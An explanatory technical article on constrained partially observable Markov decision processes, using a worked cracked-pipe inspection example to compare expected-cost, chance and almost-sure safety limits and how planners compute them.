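# Safety constraints whose cost depends on hidden state: constrained partially observable decision processes

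## What does it mean for a safety cost to depend on a state nobody fully sees?

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or constrained POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. The agent tries to maximize its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm within a limit. It gets only noisy or partial observations of the world's state, and the harm it does may depend on the part it cannot see.

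Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008) gave an early definition of the constrained POMDP in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*. One case that motivated them was the maintenance of bridges and airframes, which suffer fatigue. Tests for fatigue are imperfect, so the maintainer never knows exactly how damaged a structure is. The maintainer wants to spend little over the structure's life while keeping the probability of failure to around one in a million. Another case was a wireless device that borrows a frequency band belonging to someone else. The harm is a collision with the owner's signal, and the device can measure only part of the spectrum.

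Many limits in this literature are easier to track than that. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik, 2022) describes a screening model that caps the number of mammograms a patient has in her lifetime. Her disease is hidden, but anyone can count her mammograms. Nobody can count the risk to a bridge this way, because a bad decision and a good one usually look identical afterwards.

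### A belief in place of a state

The simplest model of this family is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent can always see the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe it with four parts: the possible states S, the available actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. If the agent takes action a in state s, it earns R(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). What happens next depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The agent therefore needs no memory, and its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can assign an action to each state.

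Memory starts to matter once the state is hidden. In a POMDP the agent receives an observation o, and an observation function Z(s′, a, o) gives the probability of that observation when action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot lost in an office building. If it reacts only to what it sees at the moment, it will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It does better to use its history, the sequence of actions and observations so far:

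hₜ = (a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Because the history keeps growing, the agent usually condenses it into a belief bₜ, the probability distribution over hidden states given that history. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, no other detail of the past would give it more information about the present state. Computing it correctly requires the correct T and Z and a correct starting belief b₀.

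Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Z(s′, aₜ, oₜ) · Σₛ T(s, aₜ, s′) bₜ(s)

The sum predicts where the world has moved after the action. The factor Z then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to one. A four-cell corridor from the 1998 paper illustrates the rule. The third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot begins with a belief of one third in each of those three. It moves east, an action that works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. It does not see the goal, which is evidence that it is not in the third cell. Its belief is now 0.1 in the first cell, 0.45 in the second and 0.45 in the fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, its belief in the fourth cell rises to 0.736.

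### A pipe that may be cracked

A smaller example is enough to compare safety limits. An operator can do a job either by running a pipe, which is cracked with probability 0.1, or by taking a detour. Running the pipe earns 10 whether or not it is cracked, but causes harm of cost 1 if it is. The detour earns 4 and causes no harm. Before choosing, the operator may inspect the pipe once for free, and the inspection gives the right answer 80% of the time whether or not the pipe is cracked.

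In the vocabulary above, the hidden state is "cracked" or "sound", the actions are to inspect, to run and to detour, and the observations are "alarm" and "clear". Inspecting does not change the pipe, so the transition part of Bayes' rule drops out and only the weighting remains. An alarm comes about in two ways:

- the pipe is cracked and the inspection is right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- the pipe is sound and the inspection is wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

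An alarm therefore has probability 0.26, and the chance of a crack after one is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. A clear result has probability 0.74, and the chance of a crack after it is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.027.

People tend to find the first posterior low. Even after an alarm, the pipe is more likely sound than cracked, because sound pipes are so much more common that false alarms outnumber true ones. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two posteriors must average back to 0.1. Inspection separates riskier occasions from safer ones, but it doesn't change the total risk until the operator acts on the result.

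### The cost the agent can compute

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) defines a POMDP as the tuple (S, A, O, T, R, Z, γ, b₀), where O is the set of observations and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A constrained POMDP adds a cost function C(s, a), which gives a non-negative cost for each state and action, and a limit ĉ. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost, counted from b₀, is at most ĉ. A designer can write the limit in other ways, some much stricter. In the pipe example, C(cracked, run) = 1 and every other cost is zero.

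The agent can know this whole table by heart and still not know what it has just been charged. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, makes the point about ordinary POMDPs, where the cost is the quantity to minimise and there is no side constraint, but it carries over unchanged. What the agent can compute is the average of the cost over its belief:

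C(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s, a)

Krishnamurthy also shows why the belief average can replace the true cost. The expected total of the true costs equals the expected total of their conditional expectations given the history, and each conditional expectation is the belief average. So a planner that uses only C(b, a) gets a policy's expected cost exactly right if the model is right. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) still introduces the belief average as the conventional definition, although it studies a more cautious measure.

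For the pipe, C(b, run) is 0.1 before the inspection, about 0.31 after an alarm and about 0.027 after a clear result. These averages are exact over many jobs, but each actual run costs either 0 or 1. An operator who runs the pipe at a belief cost of 0.31 causes either no harm or the full harm, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of any single job.

### Who sees what

So far we have considered only the agent's limited view of the state. At least two other parties matter: whoever supplies the cost signal in training and whoever checks the result. What they can see varies with how the agent obtained its policy.

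| Setting | Deployed agent | Source of the cost signal | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a known model | Lacks the state | Needs no state: the designer fills in C(s, a) for every state beforehand | Can compute average cost from the model; lacks the state of an actual run |
| Learning from experience | Lacks the state | Has the state, or a meter that responds to it | Has it only if the meter stays in place after training |
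| Training in a simulator | Lacks the state | Has the state | Has it in the simulator, usually lacks it in the field |
| Human judgement | Lacks the state | Lacks part of it | Often the same person, with the same gaps |

The second row assumes that the agent receives the cost c(sₜ, aₜ) at every step of learning, although the cost is computed from a state the agent cannot see. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption. Something in the training set-up must therefore respond to the true state, such as a gauge that registers water lost from the pipe. The policy itself acts on histories that contain only observations and actions. Costs are excluded because they are evidence about the state, so an operator who receives a cost of 1 for running the pipe knows that it is cracked. A policy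 that relied on this evidence would lack information it needs if the gauge were removed after training.

The assumption is easy to satisfy in a simulator, because the program stores every variable and can look up the cost. The simulator can also give the checker information that the agent never sees. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention the small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, where the agent sees a reward function and the experimenter judges the agent's safety with a hidden performance function. Outside a simulator, experimenters generally don't have this access to hidden information.

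Hidden state is most troublesome when people judge what is safe. Ray and colleagues cite one definition of safety under which people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent counts as safe if it never enters an unsafe one. This assumes that people can tell which state they are looking at, but whoever sets the cost can know less than whoever incurs it. For example, a supervisor who has not read the inspection report still puts the chance of a crack at 0.1, while the operator, who has read it, puts it at 0.31.

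Because of these differences, we must distinguish two costs. The true-state cost is computed from the actual hidden state and action, whether or not anyone observes it. The recorded cost is charged only when somebody observes and logs the harm. Suppose only half of all leaks from the pipe are logged. An operator who always runs the pipe then has an expected true-state cost of 0.1 per job and an expected recorded cost of 0.05.

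Nothing in the mathematics reveals that a recorded cost has replaced the true one. Krishnamurthy notes that a cost which depends on observations as well as states reduces to an ordinary cost C(s, a) once the observations are averaged out. The recorded cost is therefore a valid cost function, with 0.5 in place of 1 in the entry for running a cracked pipe. An algorithm will keep it under a limit just as well, but the designer will have limited log entries rather than the running of cracked pipes. Worse, if the agent's actions influence what gets logged, it may gain by not inspecting.

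### Why a limit and not a fine

A designer could avoid a separate limit by subtracting a fine from the reward whenever harm occurs. Helmeczi and colleagues grant that the two quantities can be merged this way but consider a separate constraint more rigorous, and the pipe example shows why. Let λ be the fine and b the current probability of a crack. The operator runs the pipe whenever 10 − λb is greater than 4. If the operator could see cracks, any fine above 6 would stop a cracked pipe from running. With the 80% inspection, the operator keeps running the pipe after an alarm until the fine passes 19.5, and after a clear result until it passes 222. The overall probability of harm is therefore 0.1 for fines below 19.5, 0.02 for fines between 19.5 and 222, and zero for fines above 222. A designer who would accept harm in one job out of twenty cannot set a fine that produces that rate. (At exactly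 19.5 the operator is indifferent after an alarm, so the fine does not determine how often to run.) The effect of a given fine also depends on the inspection's accuracy. A fine of 15 leaves the probability of harm at 0.1 with this inspection, but would reduce it to 0.01 if the inspection were right 90% of the time.

Ray and colleagues' general complaint is that designers have no formula, before training, for converting a desired level of safety into the right trade-off between reward and penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, the announcement of the accompanying benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and is fined for collisions. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a limit, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and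 Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to deep learning in general. They add that a stated limit helps accountability, because relaxing it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They confine the claim to non-negotiable requirements and admit that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

Some researchers disagree. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for the control problems it studies, some finite penalty always enforces the safety constraint and a larger one does no damage to optimality, though the smallest penalty that works often can't be computed. A large enough penalty suits a designer who wants no failures. In the pipe example, any fine above 222 makes the operator take the detour every time. A penalty like this is less useful to a designer who will tolerate some risk, as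 is usual when the state is hidden. *ROSARL* (2023) raises a different objection, that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function. That seems right, and separating the two does not remove the difficulty. The best reply from Ray and colleagues, which they offer as a conjecture, is that a prohibition such as not striking people should carry over from one task to the next, so designers need not specify it again each time.

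## How can a limit on a hidden-state cost be written, and what does each version permit?

A designer who has chosen a limit over a fine must still specify what to limit. Designers usually limit the average harm, as in the definition of a constrained POMDP above. Others limit the probability that any harm happens, or rule harm out completely. Limiting the average and limiting the probability are equivalent for a single pipe job, but they differ once the operator does several jobs.

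### Limiting the average

The expected-cost constraint requires a policy π to satisfy

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | b₀ ] ≤ ĉ

The average covers everything uncertain at the start: the hidden state, future observations and any random choices the agent makes. The agent has to check the limit only once, from the starting belief b₀.

Suppose one pipe job has a limit of 0.05 on its average cost. Without an inspection, always running the pipe has an average cost of 0.1, twice the limit. The operator may still run it half the time, for example by tossing a coin, which lowers the average cost to exactly 0.05 and earns an average of (10 + 4) / 2 = 7.

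With the 80% inspection, running the pipe after every clear result has an average cost of 0.02, which leaves 0.03 of the allowance. Running after every alarm would add 0.08, so the operator can run after only three alarms in eight. The average earnings are then 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × (0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 4) = 9.025. With a perfect inspection, running the pipes found to be sound carries no risk, so the operator can use the whole allowance to run half of the pipes known to be cracked, and earns 9.7 on average.

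An expected-cost limit therefore lets the operator run the pipe when the chance of a crack is 0.31, or even 1, as long as such occasions are rare enough. The limit also treats frequent small harms and rare large ones alike if their average cost is the same. For example, a cost of 1 in one job out of twenty and a cost of 50 in one job out of a thousand both average 0.05 per job. If the discount factor γ is below one, later harm counts for less. With γ = 0.9, a leak on the tenth job counts for only 0.39 times as much as a leak on the first, so an agent can meet the limit by postponing harm.

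### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An operator who cannot inspect can earn an average reward of 7 within the limit by tossing a coin to choose between running and detouring. Without randomizing, the operator has to detour every time and earns 4. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so such policies offer only a few combinations of cost and reward. "Always detour" has cost 0 and reward 4, while "always run" has cost 0.1 and reward 10. The limit falls between these two costs, but no deterministic policy without an inspection has a cost in that range. Choosing at random between the two policies lets the operator reach any point on the straight line that joins them, because average cost and average reward both change linearly with the probability of choosing each policy.

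The same picture shows why the operator runs the pipe after three alarms in eight. Running only after a clear result has cost 0.02 and reward 8.44, and the limit of 0.05 lies three-eighths of the way from that cost to the 0.10 cost of always running. Between these two policies, reward rises by 1.56 and cost by 0.08, a ratio of 19.5. This ratio is the fine at which the operator was indifferent about running the pipe after an alarm, but the limit also determines how often to run it. With a single limit, a mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough to achieve the best reward.

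| One job, limit 0.05 | No inspection | 80% inspection | Perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, random choice allowed | 7 | 9.025 | 9.7 |
| Expected cost, deterministic policies only | 4 | 8.44 | 9.4 |
| Almost-sure constraint | 4 | 4 | 9.4 |

Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, note that deterministic policies may have arbitrarily worse expected payoff than randomised ones. If running the pipe earned 1,000 instead of 10, the operator who can choose by coin flip would average 502, while the operator who cannot would still earn 4.

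Many researchers accept the loss anyway. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) argues that users of safety-critical systems rarely trust random decisions, and looks only for deterministic plans. The worry is reasonable, since an operator who ran a pipe after an alarm could only justify the decision by citing a coin toss. The loss also matters less when one limit covers many jobs. With ten different pipes and a total limit of 0.5, the operator can run every second pipe and reach the same average as the coin without randomness.

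### Whether harm happens, and how often

A chance constraint limits the probability that an unsafe event ever occurs. Let F be the set of state-action pairs that count as failures. In the pipe example it has one member, running a cracked pipe. The constraint is

P_π( (sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for some t | b₀ ) ≤ Δ

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues use this form in *ConstrainedZero*. They consider it intuitive for users because industries such as aviation and finance often state their requirements as a target failure probability.

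In a single job the harm is either 0 or 1, so the average harm equals the probability of harm, and a chance limit of 0.05 gives the same 7, 9.025 and 9.7 as before. If the operator runs the same pipe ten times, with no inspection and no way of noticing a leak, a cracked pipe causes harm all ten times and a sound pipe never does. The expected cost is therefore 10 × 0.1 = 1, while the probability of any harm is only 0.1. Ten different pipes, each cracked independently with probability 0.1, also have an expected cost of 1, but the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

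These differences change what the operator does. Suppose the total limit for ten jobs on the same pipe is 0.05, without discounting. Under an expected-cost constraint, the operator can run the pipe half a time on average and earns 43 over the ten jobs. Under a chance constraint, the best plan is to toss a coin once at the start, then run the pipe for all ten jobs or take the detour for all ten. This earns 70, but its expected cost is 0.5, ten times what the expected-cost constraint allows. The chance constraint gives the operator no reason to stop after the first run, because a pipe that did no harm the first time is sound, so nine more runs add nothing to the probability that harm ever happens.

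That is acceptable if only the first failure matters. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* explicitly assumes that the agent can't act after entering a risky state, as when a vehicle has crashed. The assumption doesn't suit a slow leak that nobody notices. For such harms an expected-cost limit is safer, and if each harm costs at least 1 and there is no discounting, it also keeps the probability of any harm to no more than the limit.

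The 2019 paper also shows that a chance constraint can be rewritten as an expected-cost constraint by assigning a cost only to the first failure. If the first run of a cracked pipe has a cost of 1 and every later run has a cost of 0, the expected total cost over ten runs is 0.1, which is the probability of any harm. The drawback is that the cost now depends on earlier events as well as the current state and action.

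The protection that a limit Δ gives depends on the period it covers. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, apply a chance constraint to driving. The hidden state includes other drivers' intentions, which the car infers from their movements, and a failure is a near collision with any of them. Different values of Δ give different driving styles. But the car calculates the risk from its current belief and only over its planning horizon. If it replans as it drives, each new plan may again carry a risk of up to Δ, so Δ does not limit the risk of the whole journey.

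Making one allowance cover a long period creates the opposite problem. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a fixed chance constraint becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows. With ten different pipes and Δ = 0.05, an even division leaves a risk of about 0.005 per job, and with a hundred pipes about 0.0005. An agent may then use up its allowance early and have no permitted way to finish. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* allows plans to stop early for this reason, provided the agent has a safe fallback. Its example is an underwater glider, which can float to the surface at any time. In the pipe example, the fallback is the detour. A system without a fallback may have no policy that satisfies the constraint.

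### Calculating the risk of a plan

Calculating the probability of at least one failure over many steps is harder than adding up costs, because failures at different steps may share a hidden cause. In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) systematically derived this probability for POMDPs. They call it execution risk, the probability that an agent will ever fail if it starts from a given belief and follows a given policy.

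When the state is visible, risk is straightforward to calculate because the agent can fail in only two ways: immediately, or later after surviving the current step. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) proves that the risk from a state equals the immediate risk plus the probability of surviving times the average risk from the next state.

When the state is hidden, survival is itself evidence about the state, and the calculation has to take that into account. Let a be the action that the policy takes at the current history, and let r(b, a) be the probability of immediate failure, which is the total belief in states where a fails. Now remove those states from the belief and rescale the rest:

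b̃(s) = b(s) / (1 − r(b, a)) if (s, a) is not in F, and 0 otherwise

This is the belief the agent would hold if it knew that the action had not failed. Let b̃ₒ be the result of applying Bayes' rule to b̃ with action a and observation o. The execution risk is then

er(b) = r(b, a) + (1 − r(b, a)) · Σₒ Pr(o | b̃, a) · er(b̃ₒ)

and it is zero when no steps remain. (If immediate failure is certain, the risk is simply 1.) Santana and colleagues define failure by state alone, and this version adapts the recursion to failures that depend on the action too.

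For ten runs of the same pipe, the first run has r = 0.1. Removing the cracked state from the belief leaves a pipe that is certainly sound, so the other nine runs add no risk, and the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A planner that kept using the ordinary belief would overestimate the risk. Since the operator never notices leaks, the ordinary belief in a crack stays at 0.1 however often the pipe runs. Treating each run as a new 10% risk would give a total of 0.65, which would be correct if each run used a different pipe.

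Moss and colleagues use a shortcut of this kind. Their planner combines the immediate probability of failure p with an estimate p′ of later failure as p + (1 − p)p′, which they state assumes the two events are independent. For repeated runs of one pipe, the formula overestimates the risk, which errs on the side of caution. But it can also underestimate the risk. If exactly one of two pipes is cracked, and the operator runs both without learning which, harm is certain, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A designer who relies on the shortcut should therefore check whether avoiding one failure makes a later one more likely.

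Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that the recursion also requires the planner to use different probabilities for the same observation. Suppose the operator runs the pipe once, then inspects it. In calculating reward, the chance of an alarm is 0.26, because the pipe may be cracked. In calculating the risk of a first failure, it is 0.2, because that calculation includes only pipes that are still sound. A planner that confuses the two probabilities will calculate the risk incorrectly.

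Zhitnikov and Indelman object mainly to averaging over possible observations. In their example, an agent must be safe with probability 0.7 and will receive one of three equally likely observations. Its probability of being safe is 0.1 after the first and 1 after either of the others. The average is exactly 0.7, so the plan is allowed, although one time in three the agent will very likely be in danger. Chance constraints and expected-cost constraints both have this weakness. Santana and colleagues reduce it by imposing the limit again at later beliefs where the agent still has to act, and Zhitnikov and Indelman prefer to put a threshold on each belief separately.

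### Ruling harm out

An almost-sure constraint sets the probability of failure to zero:

P_π( (sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for some t | b₀ ) = 0

This is a chance constraint with Δ = 0. If every failure has a positive cost and everything else has zero cost, it is also an expected-cost constraint with ĉ = 0, so the three definitions are equivalent in this case. Choosing actions at random no longer helps, because every action the agent takes with positive probability must be safe.

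This version of the limit depends only on the belief support, the set of hidden states that the agent still considers possible. The operator may run the pipe only if that set excludes "cracked". Without an inspection, the set still includes it, so the operator takes the detour and earns 4. The 80% inspection doesn't help, because a clear result leaves a 0.027 chance of a crack. If the operator could repeat the inspection and its errors were independent, ten clear results in a row would reduce the chance to about one in ten million, but the operator would still have to take the detour. With a perfect inspection, the operator runs the nine pipes in ten that are sound, takes the detour for the other one, and earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average.

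A perfect inspection is therefore worth 5.4 to this operator, and one that is right 99.9% of the time is worth nothing. Under the expected-cost limit of 0.05, the two are worth almost the same. Valuing them so differently seems unreasonable for a pipe, though it may be right for a reactor.

The strictness also depends on which probabilities the model sets to zero. An operator can be wrong about how likely a crack is and the constraint will still hold, because the rule doesn't use the size of that probability. But if the designer models an inspection as perfect when it actually misses one crack in a thousand, the operator will run a cracked pipe in about one job out of ten thousand, under a policy that is harmless according to the model. Most real sensors have some error rate, so a designer who wants the 9.4 has to round a small probability down to zero somewhere.

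An almost-sure constraint can allow some harm by setting a total that the agent must never exceed. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* studies the equivalent for reward, a requirement that the payoff (the total reward from a run) always stay above a threshold, not just on average. If the limit is three leaks over ten jobs on one pipe, the operator could use the pipe three times without an inspection, because even a cracked pipe would then leak only three times. The operator would use the detour for the other seven jobs and earn 58 in total.

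### When the total so far is hidden too

A limit on the distribution of the total cost, such as "at most three leaks in ten jobs, with probability at least 0.95", falls between a limit on the average and an absolute guarantee. To respect it, the agent needs to know how much of the allowance it has used. An agent that observes its costs can keep a running total and treat that as part of the state. When the cost depends on the hidden state, the agent can observe neither the cost nor the running total.

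Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, work out what the agent should track instead. They study an agent that minimises the average of U(total cost), where U is an increasing function. If U curves upwards, one very bad total weighs more than several moderate ones. This is an objective and not a limit, but the agent faces the same gap in its knowledge. In place of a belief over hidden states, it needs a joint distribution μ over the hidden state s and the accumulated cost w. For a problem with finitely many states, the update is

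μₜ₊₁(s′, w′) ∝ Z(s′, aₜ, oₜ) · Σ T(s, aₜ, s′) μₜ(s, w)

where the sum runs over the pairs (s, w) for which w + γᵗ C(s, aₜ) = w′. This is Bayes' rule as before, except that each possible state now carries its own account of past costs. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that the update gives the correct conditional distribution under any policy. They also prove, for a finite horizon and under continuity and boundedness conditions that finite problems satisfy, that some optimal policy needs only this distribution, whatever part of the state is visible and the current discount.

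Separate distributions for the state and the past cost would not be enough. Suppose a rule forbids two leaks, and the operator has run a pipe once without noticing whether it leaked. The chance that the next pipe is cracked is 0.1, and so is the chance that a leak has already happened. Another run brings the total to two leaks with probability 0.1 if it uses the same pipe, but 0.01 if it uses a different one. Both cases have the same belief about the state and the same distribution of past cost, and differ only in how the two are correlated.

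When an agent tracks the joint distribution, an observation of the current state can also change its estimate of past cost. After two runs of the same pipe, the operator estimates 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 leaks. An alarm from the 80% inspection then raises the chance of a crack to 0.31 and the estimate of past leaks to 0.62, even though the operator has not run the pipe again. An agent under a limit on total cost may therefore learn that it has probably reached the limit already.

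The joint distribution isn't needed when the cost doesn't depend on the hidden state, as with the cap on mammograms. Bäuerle and Rieder show that the update then reduces to the ordinary belief update, with the running total known. The joint distribution isn't needed for an expected-cost constraint either, because the average of a sum depends only on the averages of its parts.

Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*, give a discrete version, in which the agent maximises the probability of staying within a cost budget. Its belief covers pairs of state and remaining budget. If the agent can see its costs, as the driver of an electric car can see the battery drain, it knows its remaining budget, and the costs also reveal something about the state. Hou and colleagues assume that even an agent that can't see individual costs can tell when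 it has gone over budget, because the battery is flat or the deadline has passed. Hidden harm often lacks such a signal. For example, a pipe can keep working after it has leaked more than the operator was allowed.

Chatterjee and colleagues combine a guarantee about the total with the usual aim of a high average. Their agent maximises its expected discounted payoff among policies that satisfy

P_π( payoff ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − α

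They use two policies to show why the combination is useful. The first gives a reward of 10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 100. The second gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 99. An agent that maximizes only the average chooses the first. If it must also receive at least 100 with probability 0.99, only the second is allowed.

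The paper shows how to turn this into a chance-constrained problem. Each state becomes a triple of the original state, the time step and the discounted reward so far, and reaching the last step with a discounted reward below τ counts as a failure. For an infinite horizon, the calculation stops once discounting has made all later rewards negligible, which introduces a small error.

A guarantee of this kind protects against harm only if harm lowers the payoff. In the pipe example, the operator earns 10 whether or not the pipe is cracked, so a guaranteed payoff would not prevent any leaks. The designer could subtract something for each leak, but would then have to choose the size of the fine again. Subtracting for leaks also breaks the assumption of observable rewards, under which Chatterjee and colleagues solve their problem. They assume that states that look the same to the agent give the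 same reward, so the agent can always work out its payoff so far. They call this natural, and many standard test problems satisfy it. Once the payoff includes harm from an unseen crack, a sound pipe and a cracked one look the same but give different rewards, so the operator again has to track a joint distribution over the state of the pipe and the harm already done.

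## Which limits can be computed when the model is known?

After a designer sets a limit, a planner has to find a policy that respects it. This is easiest when the planner has a complete model before the agent acts: the transition and observation probabilities, the cost table and the starting belief. We could list the sensible policies for one pipe job by hand, but over many steps the list becomes too long for any computer. What the planner can still guarantee then depends on the kind of limit the designer chose.

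### Treating beliefs as states

A planner can treat the belief as the state, which turns a constrained POMDP into a constrained MDP, the version of the problem in which the agent sees the state. Taking action a from belief b earns the average reward R(b, a) and incurs the average cost C(b, a). The agent then receives observation o with probability Pr(o | b, a), and Bayes' rule gives the next belief.

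A linear programme can solve a constrained MDP with finitely many states. It chooses numbers that maximise one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. Here the numbers are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the safety limit adds one more constraint to the programme.

The difficulty is the number of beliefs. This number stays small if the pipe never changes. Each alarm from the 80% inspection multiplies the odds of a crack by four and each clear result divides them by four, so the order of the results doesn't matter. Ten inspections can produce 1,024 different sequences of results but only 11 different beliefs. If the pipe can also crack between inspections, an early alarm affects the final belief differently from a late one, so sequences with the same number of alarms can lead to different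 beliefs. An agent with three actions and two possible observations has 6¹⁰ possible histories after ten steps, or about 60 million, and around 10⁴⁸⁸ deterministic policies for those steps.

Helmeczi and colleagues choose a grid of beliefs and approximate the movements between them, which reduces the problem to a linear programme of manageable size. When they simulated the resulting policies, some exceeded the cost limit. An extreme grid shows how this can happen. Suppose the grid for the pipe contains only the beliefs 0 and 1, and the planner treats a belief of 0.31 as a 31% chance of being at 1 and a 69% chance of being at 0. This amounts to assuming that the operator will know whether the pipe is cracked, so the planner calculates that no harm will occur. A real operator with a belief of 0.31 who follows those weights runs the pipe 69% of the time and causes harm about 21% of the time.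 A finer grid reduces the error, but the planner's own cost figure is not evidence that the policy is within the limit.

### How hard the exact problem is

An ordinary POMDP is a constrained POMDP whose limit is too loose to matter, so every hardness result for POMDPs also applies to constrained POMDPs. What those results rule out depends on how far ahead the agent has to plan.

Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable for an unlimited horizon. As *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) restates the theorem, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy achieves a required performance, measured by either total discounted reward or average reward per step. The theorem concerns policies that may keep changing their behaviour indefinitely. If the agent has to choose its action from the current observation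 alone, without the memory that is valuable when the state is hidden, the problem becomes NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case.

The discounted problems covered by the theorem can still be approximated as closely as needed, because a planner can ignore the distant future. If γ is 0.9 and no step costs more than 1, for example, everything after the 66th step adds less than 0.01 to the total. The planner may still never settle a case that lies exactly on the limit. By contrast, the 2011 paper shows that no algorithm can approximate the best long-run average reward to within a fixed error, even for agents that observe nothing. So a designer who wants to limit the average rate of leaks over an indefinite period can't expect a general method.

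With a finite horizon, an algorithm always exists, but it may take too long to be practical. *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2018) cites the standard result that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-complete, which means that it needs only a reasonable amount of memory but no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* notes that even approximate solutions are intractable when the horizon can grow with the size of the problem.

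The same paper gives a positive result for a horizon that is fixed in advance. Khonji, Jasour and Williams present a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for deterministic policies under either an expected-cost constraint or a chance constraint. For any error ε the designer chooses, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model and with 1/ε. The horizon has to be fixed because the number of histories grows exponentially with it. Three or four steps are manageable, but with ten steps even our agent with three actions has 60 million histories. *Approximability and efficient algorithms for constrained fixed-horizon POMDPs with durative actions* (Khonji, 2023) later extended the model to actions that take different lengths of time.

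Part of the difficulty comes from ruling out randomization. Suppose an operator has a hundred pipes with different risks and earnings, and one limit on the total expected harm. Without randomization, choosing the most valuable set of pipes that fits within the limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but easy to approximate. If randomization is allowed, the operator can rank the pipes by extra earnings per unit of risk, run them in that order, and randomize only on the pipe that would exceed the limit.

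Deterministic choices cause this trouble even when the state is fully observable. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan gives a polynomial-time method for constrained MDPs that covers expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints together. Its policies earn at least as much reward as the best permitted policy, but they may exceed the limit by a small amount ε. McMahan also proves that this is the best possible guarantee unless P = NP. A designer who needs the limit to hold exactly can therefore give the planner a slightly stricter limit.

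### Column generation: putting a price on cost

We saw earlier that a fine alone cannot produce every level of risk, and that with one limit the best policy is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies. Column generation uses both facts to search for the right fine and mixture together, and it only has to solve POMDPs without constraints. Walraven and Spaan take the basic method from Yost and Washburn (2000).

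Suppose the planner could list every deterministic policy k with its expected reward Vₖ and expected cost Cₖ. It would then choose a probability xₖ for each policy by solving

maximise Σ Vₖxₖ subject to Σ Cₖxₖ ≤ ĉ, Σ xₖ = 1, xₖ ≥ 0

The list is far too long, but the best mixture needs very few of the policies on it. The algorithm therefore starts with one policy and adds others only when they could improve the mixture:

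1. Put the policy with the lowest expected cost on the list.
2. Solve the linear programme for the policies listed so far. Besides the mixture, the solution gives a price λ, which is the extra reward that one more unit of permitted cost would bring.
3. Solve an ordinary POMDP in which the reward is R(s, a) − λC(s, a).
4. Calculate the expected reward and cost of the resulting policy and add it to the list.
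5. Return to step 2, and stop when the price no longer changes.

For one pipe job with the 80% inspection and a limit of 0.05, this takes three rounds.

| Round | Best mixture so far | Its reward | Price λ | Best policy at that price | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always detour | 4 | 0 | Always run | 10 |
| 2 | Half always run, half always detour | 7 | 60 | Run only after a clear result | 10.24 |
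| 3 | 5/8 run only after a clear result, 3/8 always run | 9.025 | 19.5 | Nothing better | 9.025 |

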